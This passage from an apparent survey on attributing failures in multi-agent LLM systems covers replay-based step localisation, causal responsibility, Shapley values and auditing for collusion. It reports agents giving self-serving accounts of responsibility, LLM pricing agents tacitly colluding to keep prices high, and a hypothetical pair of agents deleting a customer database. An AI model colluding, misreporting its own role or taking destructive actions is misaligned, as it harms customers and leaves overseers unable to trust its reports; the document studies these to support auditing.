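High scores elsewhere may reflect where the labelled steps fall. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied single customer-service agents that often failed by giving up. A rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. When they kept only failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind. Several published methods still clearly beat such rules on other datasets.

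### Runs with several culprits or none

All of these scores assume that a failed run has one right answer. When any of several corrections would have prevented the failure, researchers get a single answer by choosing the earliest. *ReCast* (2026) describes the resulting root cause as "unique by definition", which is accurate because the rule, not the run, makes it unique. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) avoids some of the confusion by distinguishing the step where the run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

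Sometimes correcting any single step would not prevent the failure. Suppose the chair order has no Checker, and the Planner also gives the deadline as 1 April instead of 1 March. If we correct only the deadline, B still seems to deliver on 10 February, so the Analyst chooses B. If we correct only the delivery date to 10 March, it is still before 1 April, so the Analyst still chooses B. Both mistakes contributed to the failure, but neither passes the test for a decisive error. An investigator who suspects this should try correcting pairs of steps. Dividing responsibility between the two mistakes then requires a theory of causation or shared credit.

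A failure may also have no action after which the agent can no longer complete the task. Naagarajan and Streif looked for the first such action in 596 failures and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' test might still identify the decision to stop, but a developer would learn little from that about why the agent stopped.

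Other runs go wrong gradually. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by restarting a coding agent many times from different points in a failed run. If 60% of restarts from just before a step succeed and 20% of those from just after it do, the step lowered the agent's chance of success by 40 percentage points. In a failed run, the decreases minus any increases add up to the agent's original chance of success, so several steps can share the responsibility.

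The researchers did this for 47 failed runs, using an average of 331 restarts for each. In 17 of them, a single drop accounted for at least half of the loss in the chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several drops. The largest drop often came early, when the agent adopted a wrong idea while reading files, before it had changed any code.

They also asked four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step where the agent's chance of success dropped most. The researchers measured that chance before and after 95 of the steps the models named, and found no drop at 64. The two GPT-6 models also each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human expert did not clearly do better, since 5 of the 10 steps measured from the expert's answers showed no drop.

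The score of 7 out of 188 understates the models' ability, because the largest drop is itself hard to locate. When the researchers simulated repeating their own measurements, they found the same step only 28% of the time. But restarting at the step a model named lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, while restarting at the point the measurements indicated raised it from 44% to 57%. These results come from single agents working on code, and errors that pass between agents may be easier or harder to find.

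### Disagreement among experts

Experts reading the same trace often blame different steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first may blame an early decision to write code, while another sees nothing wrong with it.

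Instructions with a clear rule for choosing one step also make it easier for experts to agree, but the other steps that contributed to the failure still matter. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to choose one agent and one step. Before the annotators discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, two annotators scored 0.78 for steps on a similar scale.

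Who&When understates how well language models attribute failures, In and colleagues argue, because it marks reasonable alternatives as wrong. They had models rank the suspicious steps and compared the rankings with experts' votes. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. Combining models from different developers raised the score to up to 0.50. This supports using several models to list suspicious steps. It is weaker evidence that they can find causes, because the score measures agreement with experts and nobody reran the runs to check the experts' answers.

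An auditor can keep all the plausible candidates and test the most important ones by replay. Some datasets already allow for more than one responsible agent or step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels every step that contributed to a failure, and *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault, each at several steps.

### Asking the agents who was responsible

Asking the agents themselves would take much less work. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026), Okada, Garg and colleagues tested how far such answers reflect behaviour. They paired 800 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, in a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food. Places with more food had a higher risk of attack by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result, then each player divided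 the credit or blame between the two of them.

People who gave more weight to their partner's interests when choosing also tended to be less self-serving in assigning credit and blame (a correlation of −0.25). For the agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it almost disappeared (−0.04) once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's statements about responsibility were therefore a very weak guide to how willing it was to compromise.

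However, the statements followed patterns similar to those seen in people. Agents accepted more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, and they claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though this bias was smaller than in people. The study covers one older model and a game in which both players affect every result, so it does not measure how often an agent would wrongly deny causing a failure. Okada and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on self-reports for oversight. An investigator can use an agent's account to find steps worth testing, but should not treat it as evidence of what caused the failure.

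### What a trace must record

The chair order shows why an investigator needs more than the agents' messages.

| Record | What an investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| The user's request, the final result and the test of success | Whether the run failed, and in what way |
| Each agent's model version, instructions and tools, and the code connecting the agents | Whether the Checker had a duty to open B's page |
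| The full input to every step | Which delivery date the Analyst saw |
| Every output, with the agent's name, step number and time | Who introduced the wrong date, and when |
| Every tool call, with its inputs, results and errors | Whether B's page had the wrong date or the Searcher miscopied it |
| The version of each shared file or record that an agent read or changed | Whether one agent influenced another without sending a message |
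| Saved states of the environment, and the models' sampling settings | Whether correcting a step would have changed the result |

TraceElephant includes most of the first five kinds of record. The sixth matters more when agents work in parallel. For example, if two agents edit a file at once, the order of their messages may not show which version each saw. The definitions behind Who&When, AgenTracer and TraceElephant all assume that one agent acts at a time.

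Replay requires what the last row describes, and systems already in use often lack it. Even careful records do not always make replay possible. Shen, Tang and colleagues saved the state of the environment at regular intervals and checked every repeated command against the original, but could exactly reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs. The other 24 printed values that changed each time.

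## Dividing an outcome among the agents

In the chair order with no Checker, the Searcher's wrong delivery date and the Planner's wrong deadline were each enough to make the Analyst choose supplier B. Lawyers often test whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. This but-for test works well when the act was necessary for the harm, but here it identifies neither agent as a cause, so the failure would seem to have no cause.

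### Causes that were not necessary

The but-for test also fails when one agent causes an outcome that another would have caused moments later. Suppose two agents that tidy a server both decide to delete the same customer database, and Agent 1's command deletes it a second before Agent 2's command runs. Agent 1 destroyed the database, but the company would have lost it even without Agent 1. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have.

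Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual causation" to deal with such cases, and have revised it since. In the version that Halpern (2015) gives in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There are some other facts (possibly none) such that, if we hold them as they actually were and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
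3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

In the database case, we can hold fixed the fact that Agent 2's command deleted nothing. If we then remove Agent 1's command, the database survives, so Agent 1's command was a cause. Agent 2's command was not a cause, because if we remove it instead, Agent 1 still deletes the database, whatever else we hold fixed.

In the chair order, neither mistake passes the test alone. If we correct both together, the Analyst chooses supplier A, so the cause is the pair of mistakes and each one is part of it. Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts each mistake as a cause by itself, because it lets us suppose that other facts had been different. If the Planner had given the right deadline, for example, the Searcher's mistake would have determined the choice of supplier. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition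 is the right one, and judges them by how useful they are.

The answer also depends on which facts the investigator includes. If the record contains only the two commands and the missing database, nothing distinguishes Agent 1 from Agent 2. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective for this sort of reason. An investigator can at least state which facts they included, and can distinguish the two agents in this case if the trace includes the result of every tool call.

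### From causes to degrees of responsibility

Suppose eleven agents vote on whether to release a program, and the majority decides. If the vote is 6–5 in favour, each of the six who voted yes could have stopped the release by voting no. If it is 11–0, no single agent could have, and it seems natural to hold each less responsible.

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern quantify this intuition using the original definition of causation. They define k as the smallest number of other facts that would have to be different for the outcome to depend on the event. The event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it was not a cause.

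| Vote | Other votes that must change first | Each yes-voter's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

The same calculation works for an overloaded job queue. Suppose ten agents each send 30 requests a second to a queue that can handle 200. Removing one agent still leaves 270 requests a second, so no agent passes the but-for test. But if three others had sent nothing, the remaining seven would have sent 210, and any one of them could have prevented the overload by stopping. Each agent's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/4.

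These degrees of responsibility are not shares of the outcome, because they don't add up to a fixed total. They total 6 for the six voters in the 6–5 vote and about 1.8 for the eleven in the unanimous vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. They also depend on which suppositions we allow. Agent 1's degree of responsibility for the lost database is 1/2 if we have to suppose that Agent 2 never issued its command, but 1 if we may hold fixed that Agent 2's command deleted nothing.

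Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, because someone can cause harm without being able to foresee it. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, the degree of responsibility each could expect to have before firing. An investigator can estimate an AI agent's degree of blame from the full input the agent received before it acted. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that moral responsibility also depends on intentions and on what else the person could have done, so neither number is enough to determine it.

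Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI agents. *CAM* (2026) uses actual causation to find which intermediate outputs matter most when a group of agents writes code, and adapts the idea of responsibility to rank those outputs.

### Dividing 70 points among three agents

Developers often want to divide an outcome into shares for each agent that add up to the whole, for example to decide which agent to improve. The usual method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Suppose a coder, a tester and a technical writer together score 70 points on a software task, and the developer has also tried every smaller team.

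| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| Coder | 20 |
| Tester | 0 |
| Writer | 10 |
| Coder and tester | 60 |
| Coder and writer | 30 |
| Tester and writer | 10 |
| All three | 70 |

We imagine assembling the team one agent at a time and record how much each agent adds when it joins. That amount can depend on which agents have already joined, so we repeat this for every possible order and average each agent's contributions.

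| Order of joining | Coder adds | Tester adds | Writer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, tester, writer | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Coder, writer, tester | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Tester, coder, writer | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Tester, writer, coder | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Writer, coder, tester | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Writer, tester, coder | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **40** | **20** | **10** |

In general, if v(S) is the score of a team S and there are n agents, agent i's Shapley value is

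φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every team S that does not include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total; an agent that never adds anything gets nothing; agents that add the same amount to every team get the same share; and if the scores for two tasks are added together, each agent's share is the sum of its shares for the separate tasks. The rule gives each yes-voter 1/6 of the result when the vote is 6–5 and 1/11 when it is 11–0.

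### The 40 points that belong to a pair

The tester's value of 20 is easy to misread because nothing in the table of scores corresponds to it. If the developer removed the tester, the team would lose 40 points, and the tester working alone would score 0.

We can see where it comes from by separating what agents contribute alone from what they contribute only together. The coder contributes 20 alone and the writer 10. The coder and tester together score 60, which is 40 more than the sum of their separate scores, so their joint contribution is 40. A larger team's joint contribution is its score minus the contributions of all the smaller teams within it. For all three agents, this is 70 − 20 − 10 − 40 = 0. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi.

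| Source of the points | Amount | Coder's share | Tester's share | Writer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| Writer alone | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| Coder and tester jointly | 40 | 20 | 20 | – |
| **Total** | **70** | **40** | **20** | **10** |

The Shapley value always splits a joint contribution equally among the agents required to produce it. The equal split is a convention, because no experiment on the team could show that the tester deserves 20 of the 40 points rather than 10 or 30. Neither agent can produce any of those points alone. Game theorists have also defined weighted versions that split joint contributions unequally.

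An equal split can hide whether one mistake was enough to cause the failure or both were necessary. Either mistake was enough in the chair order, but another run might fail only if both occur. If we count the failure as 1, the Shapley value of each mistake is one half in both cases.

| | Either mistake is enough | Both mistakes are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each mistake | 1/2 | 1/2 |
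| Failure prevented by correcting one | 0 | 1 |
| Joint contribution of the pair | −1 | +1 |

A developer who sees only "1/2 each" cannot tell whether fixing one mistake would solve the problem. The developer can tell from the sign of the joint contribution, which is negative when either mistake alone causes the problem and positive when the problem requires both. Redundancy and synergy, measured in bits, make a similar distinction.

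Interaction indices give these joint amounts instead of splitting them. For a pair of agents, the Shapley interaction index measures how much more the two add together than separately, averaged over the teams they might join. The coder and tester add 40 extra points whether or not the writer is present, so their index is 40, and the other two pairs have an index of 0. If some points need three agents, the index by convention adds half of those points to each pair among them.

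*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculated interaction indices and Harsanyi dividends for five components of a single agent's instructions. Five components have only 32 combinations, so it could test them all. It found 183 cases in which a component helped more when added to a larger combination than to a smaller one, as the tester does when the coder is present. Adding whichever component helps most at each step is therefore an unreliable way to choose components.

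### What an action changes through other agents

An agent's action can affect the result directly, by changing the environment, or indirectly, by changing what other agents do. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these effects. In its main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treated a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overruled the AI and given vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

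The calculation compares what happened with two imagined versions.

| The clinician's and AI's later decisions | The patient's condition responds to | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| As they were | Ventilation | 0% (the treatment failed) |
| As they would have been after vasopressors | Ventilation | 37.4% |
| As they would have been after vasopressors | Vasopressors | 82% |

Changing only the later decisions raises the chance of success by 37.4 percentage points, which is 45.6% of the total effect. Changing the patient's response as well adds the other 44.6 points, or 54.4%. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the 37.4 points between the two decision-makers, giving the AI the larger share. The researchers suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for step 10 if the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's later decisions.

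The order of the two changes matters. If we changed the patient's response first and kept the later decisions as they were, the two separate effects would not necessarily add up to 82 points, because some of the benefit may need both the drug and later decisions that suit it. The researchers' formula includes any such joint effect in the patient's part. This is also a convention, though a less visible one than the equal split in the Shapley value.

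Measuring each agent's effect separately and adding the results is even less accurate. The researchers examined 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments, each of which would have changed the expected outcome by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95%.

A second experiment used a language model to plan the work of two agents delivering objects on a grid. The researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending that agent to a different destination. The method gave the planner no share of the effect, because only the delivery agents can move anything. This is a risk when auditing groups with a lead agent, which may influence everything the group does without directly changing the environment. Both experiments ran in simulators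 and relied on assumptions about how chance works in them. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that real systems often violate such assumptions.

### The number of possible teams

Calculating a Shapley value exactly requires testing every possible team. Three agents can form 8 teams, counting the empty one, seven can form 128, and the 45 agents that searched for security flaws can form about 35 trillion. Those 45 agents also started from the same prompt, so the Shapley value over many fresh runs would give each of them 1/45 of the credit. The developer would learn nothing from this about what each agent did in a particular run.

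Some teams need no testing because they cannot produce anything. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied seven agents that trade shares: three analysts, three agents that summarise the outlook, and a trader. A team makes no trades, and so gets a value of zero, unless it has the trader, at least one analyst and at least one agent that summarises the outlook. That leaves 49 teams to test. Many of these give an agent the same inputs, so the researchers reused its saved output. Together, these two steps reduced the number of calls to a language model from 448 to 73.

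Every five trading days, the system rewrote the instructions of the agent with the lowest value. This improved returns on all four shares tested, in both a rising and a falling market. For Meta's shares in the rising market, the return was 13.7% instead of 4.4%. But Xia and colleagues did not test rewriting the instructions of a randomly chosen agent, so the improvement may have come from the rewriting itself rather than from choosing the agent with the lowest value.

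Developers also use Shapley values as rewards in training. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports average improvements of 23.66% over single-agent systems and 14.05% over other multi-agent systems on four sets of questions.

For larger calculations, researchers usually test a random sample of orders. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, divided responsibility among individual actions in simulated crises, such as a sudden burst of volatility in a market with ten traders. A typical market run had about 270 actions. In versions with 20 actions, which were small enough to calculate exactly, 1,000 sampled orders gave almost the same values as the exact calculation.

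Replacing the ten highest-valued actions with safe ones reduced market risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. Replacing ten random actions changed it by less than 10%. In a simulated economy, the reduction was 33% to 57% for four models but only 1% for Qwen-Plus. AgenTracer's method, which also uses replay, did better in some settings, including the simulated social network with Llama 3.1 8B (33% against 26%).

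Analysing a single run takes much less computation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses a language model to identify which earlier statements each part of the final answer relied on. If part of the answer needed statements from two agents, they share the credit for it equally. On 50 medical questions, this method averaged 13.7 calls per question, compared with 95.9 for exact Shapley values with three agents. Its rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the exact ones. Removing each agent in turn gave a correlation of 0.58 and took 54.8 calls.

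This was the easiest possible case because the three agents did not influence one another. In groups whose agents did interact, Jiang and colleagues compared each agent's share of the credit with how far the score fell when they corrupted that agent's output. The average correlation was 0.87 for moderate or severe corruption and 0.61 for mild corruption. They also found that some agents contributed little to the answer but could ruin it if attacked, so a small share of the credit is not evidence that an agent is safe to ignore.

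With a million agents, even sampling is impractical. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns by assuming that the outcome is a known formula of each agent's characteristics. It then calculates how the formula's value builds up as all the characteristics increase together. The paper tested this method on 1.67 million human users of the social network Bluesky. On one technology topic, the 10% of users with the most followers received 24% of the credit for the topic's popularity. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same group received 48%. These shares describe the formula and, as the paper acknowledges, do not show what would have happened without those users.

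### Random outputs

The software example gives each team a single score, but a real team's score varies from run to run. Suppose the scores are success rates, so that the full team succeeds in 70% of runs. Ten runs of each of the seven teams would be enough to estimate the tester's value of 20 only to within about 16 points either way. With 100 runs of each, or 700 in total, the margin would be about 5 points.

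Random variation can also break some of the conditions that make the Shapley value attractive. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that these conditions hold for fixed outputs but can fail if the model produces a new output each time. For example, two identical agents may receive different shares because their runs happened to turn out differently.

Even with its temperature set to 0, so that it always picks the likeliest next word, a model can answer the same prompt differently. This was true of the model used in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of agents playing social-deduction games. The researchers therefore replayed each day of the game without changing anything and used the variation between replays as a baseline. They also reused the recorded outputs up to the first changed speech, so that earlier events could not differ by chance.

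Xia and colleagues reuse outputs more widely, which is correct only if an agent always gives the same output for the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids reusing a team's score across orders, because reuse makes the result look more certain than it is. It applies the Shapley value to the steps of a single agent. In a test on an artificial system that failed only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. The method has not yet passed a similar test on real agents, where the right answer is harder to know.

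### Removing an agent changes the others

Calculating an agent's Shapley value requires scoring the team without that agent, but there are several ways to leave an agent out, and they measure different things. If a developer removes the tester and runs the team again, the coder may check its own work more carefully. The drop in score then measures what the tester adds after the other agents have adapted. If the coder instead waits for a test report that never comes, the drop mostly measures how badly the harness handles a missing agent.

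Tang and colleagues avoid such reactions by making the other agents repeat their recorded actions. No agent makes a new decision, so each rerun needs only the simulator, which helps make thousands of samples practical. But the traders cannot respond to the calmer market that a safe action might have produced. The researchers also kept the other agents' actions fixed when they tested their results by replacing actions, so the 51–78% reductions may not carry over to a market in which traders can react.

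Language models can estimate how each smaller team would have done without rerunning the task, but their estimates can be wrong. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared such estimates with the results of removing agents. When the agents worked independently, smaller teams did badly, but the language models gave them moderate scores and tended to rank them in the wrong order, with correlations of −0.77 to −0.72. On one set of programming problems, half of the teams scored zero because they had no coder. Such results can make the coder look extremely valuable, though they mainly show that a team cannot write programs without one.

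A less disruptive method keeps every agent and changes one message. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) takes a point in a recorded run, asks the agent for alternative messages and continues the run from each one. The message's credit depends on how its results compare with those of the alternatives. Credit based on four continuations correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16, whereas a model trained to predict the credit reached 0.29. The comparison is valid only if the trace records everything that affects the agents' later behaviour, including any memory they use. It measures whether the agent could have sent a better message, not whether the group needs that agent.

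### Outcomes for which no agent is responsible

All of these methods divide an outcome among the agents. Shapley values must add up to the whole outcome, so they assign all of a harm to the agents even if every agent acted reasonably. Philosophers who study human groups take more seriously the possibility that nobody in the group is responsible.

Suppose a panel of three agents may approve a payment only if it is authorised, affordable and reversible. The panel votes on each condition separately.

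| | Authorised? | Affordable? | Reversible? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Agent 2** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Agent 3** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority on each condition** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The panel approves the payment although every agent on it judged the payment unacceptable. This is a stronger form of the discursive dilemma. If the payment does harm, each agent can truthfully report that judgment.

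Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply that this conclusion is too quick and results from how philosophers have analysed such cases. In the example, two agents voted for each of the three verdicts, and the harness combined those verdicts as its rules required. One could therefore hold each agent responsible for the verdicts it supported.

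But then nobody is responsible for the payment as a whole. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call an outcome for which no one is responsible a responsibility void. They call responsibility fragmented when different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They prove that, for a large class of situations, a decision procedure that rules out voids must either allow fragmentation or let one member dictate the result.

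Whether voids exist may also depend on whether the members are competing or cooperating. In team reasoning, one account of cooperation, each member asks "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?". Under an analysis based on this account, there are no voids among competitors, and whether there are voids among cooperators depends on whether they are uncertain about the outside world or about what the others will do. The two agents that tossed coins to choose a date format were uncertain about what the other would do, and since either format would have been fine, it is hard to say what either agent did wrong.

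Members' combined responsibility can fall short of the harm even when some of them are clearly responsible. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) discusses the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible case. Several individuals were responsible for the spill, but on leading theories their combined responsibility may not cover all the harm.

One solution for a human organisation is to hold the group itself responsible. A company can pay compensation, apologise and change its rules. A group of AI agents usually has no money and may exist only until the end of a task. A longer-lived group could store a new rule in its shared memory, but this would only help prevent the next failure. It is also unclear whether a language model can be morally responsible for anything. If it cannot, an investigator who traces a harm only as far as the agents has found no one responsible for it, and has to continue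 the search among the people who built, deployed or instructed them.

The designer of the date-format system is a good candidate for the cause of its failures. Replacing one agent with a better model would not help, because a fixed choice by one agent still matches the other's coin toss only half the time. Specifying a format for both would reduce the failure rate from 50% to zero. The designer's omission therefore passes the but-for test, while neither agent's choice to toss a coin does. An investigator can show this by including the harness and its rules among the components to change, instead of dividing the whole outcome among the agents.

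Passing that test shows that the designer contributed to the failure, but blame also depends on what the designer knew or should have known. Leaving out the date format might be excusable in the first system of its kind, but much less so once the designer has seen a program fail because its parts used different formats.

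## Testing for coordination that no single agent reveals

The two agents that tossed coins to choose a date format failed because their choices didn't match. In a market, an auditor worries instead that agents which should be competing match too well. Suppose three sellers' agents all raise the price of a kettle from 20 to 25 dollars on the same morning. They may have agreed to this by sending messages. They may have coordinated tacitly, each having learned that the others match both price rises and cuts. Or the rises may have a common cause, such as a shared model or a higher wholesale price, and each agent would have raised its price whatever the others did.

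A test of one seller would show the same rise in all three cases, but closing the sellers' private channels would prevent it only in the first.

Copies of one model can look coordinated when they are not. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", and that several agents, in more than one run, titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

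Agents may also match deliberately. People who have to meet in a city without arranging a place tend to pick a famous landmark. Options that stand out like this are called focal points, and *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how people and more than 20 models use them. Copies of one model presumably find the same options obvious, so they may match whether or not they are trying to. An auditor can distinguish deliberate from accidental matching by changing what the agents stand to gain. For example, the auditor could tell some agents that they will do better if their branch names match, tell others that they will do better if the names differ, and give the rest no incentive. If "mvp-game-loop" is equally common in all three conditions, the agents are probably not taking one another into account.

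### Holding shared inputs fixed

Shared information can also make agents' behaviour correlated. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all see more demand during the week. If they all charge more on those nights, their prices are correlated without any collusion. To allow for this, an auditor can compare nights with similar demand and check whether the prices are still correlated. This table shows invented results for two pairs of hotels over 200 nights.

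| Nights | High prices at each hotel | Both high, if independent | Both high, hotels A and B | Both high, hotels C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 busy | 90 | 81 | 81 | 88 |
| 100 quiet | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| All 200 | 100 | 50 | 82 | 96 |

Demand explains why A and B often charge the high price on the same night. Over all 200 nights, they both charge it on 82, which looks coordinated because independent choices would give 50. But on busy nights they both charge it 81 times, which is what we would expect from two hotels that each independently charge the high price 90% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The quiet nights also fit. C and D match more often than demand can explain, so something else links them.

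*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on language models bidding in simulated auctions. The researchers gave 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts each, then removed the part of every bid that the public features of the item could explain. The remainders had a correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model and 0.0001 between agents on different models. The agents exchanged no messages, so a shared model was enough to link them slightly. When the researchers accounted for only two of the six public features, the same-model correlation was 0.110. An auditor who overlooks a shared input can therefore mistake its effect for coordination.

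Links like these can do harm even if nobody intends them. Suppose two bidders each bid an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the higher one averages 2/3, but if they are always equal, it averages 1/2. The auctioneer then receives a quarter less on average, although each bidder's record looks the same in both cases. Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one bidder's record detects such a link no more often than it raises false alarms, provided the shared part of the bids is drawn anew each round.

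The auditor has to choose carefully which inputs to hold fixed, because demand and costs come from outside the group but the sellers set the past prices themselves. If C and D each copy what the other charged the night before, an auditor who compares only nights with the same past prices will find that they choose independently, and will miss the tacit coordination.

Even a link that survives the right comparison may come from a shared model, because two copies can respond alike to details that the auditor did not list. To settle this, the auditor can run the sellers again, replacing the current rival prices that each seller sees with prices from a different earlier run. If the sellers still move together, they cannot be reacting to one another. If they stop, the auditor can restore the real prices but keep private channels closed, to test whether the sellers need messages to coordinate.

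Regulators can rarely run such experiments in a real market, and honest traders' behaviour may already be strongly correlated. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 bidders competing to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a blockchain. A test that flags no more than 5% of honest pairs would have to ignore every correlation below a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81, and more data would not lower that threshold. Part of the difficulty is that one operator can lawfully bid under several names, and in this market 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 operators. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market instead of trying to detect conspiracies.

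### Why competition pushes prices towards cost

Pricing is the best-studied case of coordination between algorithms, partly because economists can calculate what competing sellers would charge. The simplest model is the Bertrand game, in which sellers of identical products choose their prices at the same time. Every customer buys from the cheapest seller, and sellers tied for the lowest price share the customers.

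Suppose two sellers each pay 10 dollars for a kettle and there are 100 customers. If both charge 20 dollars, they split the customers and each earns a profit of 500 dollars. A seller that charges 19 instead gets every customer and earns 900, so its rival has a reason to charge 18, and the undercutting continues. At 12 dollars, undercutting again no longer raises profit, because 100 sales at a profit of 1 dollar earn no more than 50 sales at a profit of 2. The competitive price is therefore a dollar or two above cost. If the products differ, some customers will stay with the more expensive seller, and the competitive price is higher.

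Repeating the game changes the incentives. If the price stays at 20 dollars for ten rounds, each seller earns 5,000 dollars. A seller that undercuts in the first round earns 900 dollars in that round, but only 1,800 in total if this drives the price down to 12 dollars for the other nine. The threat of a price war can therefore keep prices high without any agreement.

### High prices without an agreement

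In 2020, Emilio Calvano and his co-authors showed that a simple algorithm could discover this strategy for itself. The algorithm, Q-learning, learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward in each situation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithms learned to answer a price cut by lowering their own price, then slowly raising it again. The result was influential but disputed. Hartline and his co-authors mention one re-examination which concluded that the simulations were not enough to show that such algorithms systematically learn to collude. The result's practical relevance was also in doubt, because Q-learning needs long and costly training before it can be used.

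Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, but could not send messages and was not told that its rival was also a computer program. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit. Some were also told to avoid actions that would undermine profitability, and others were told that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both groups set prices above the competitive level, but the group told to avoid undermining profitability set much higher prices and earned close to a monopolist's profits. An auditor would have found no mention of collusion in either set of instructions.

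The agents also wrote notes to themselves between rounds, and some of these notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of the same runs and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence containing such a warning. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is better evidence than the notes alone, because an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. However, the test does not show how much of the original price rise came from concern about price wars, which only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned.

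High prices also appeared with the newer GPT-5.2 and between sellers that used different pricing algorithms. Using different algorithms may still limit price increases. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which prices rose by about 22%, but by only 7% to 10% when the agents differed.

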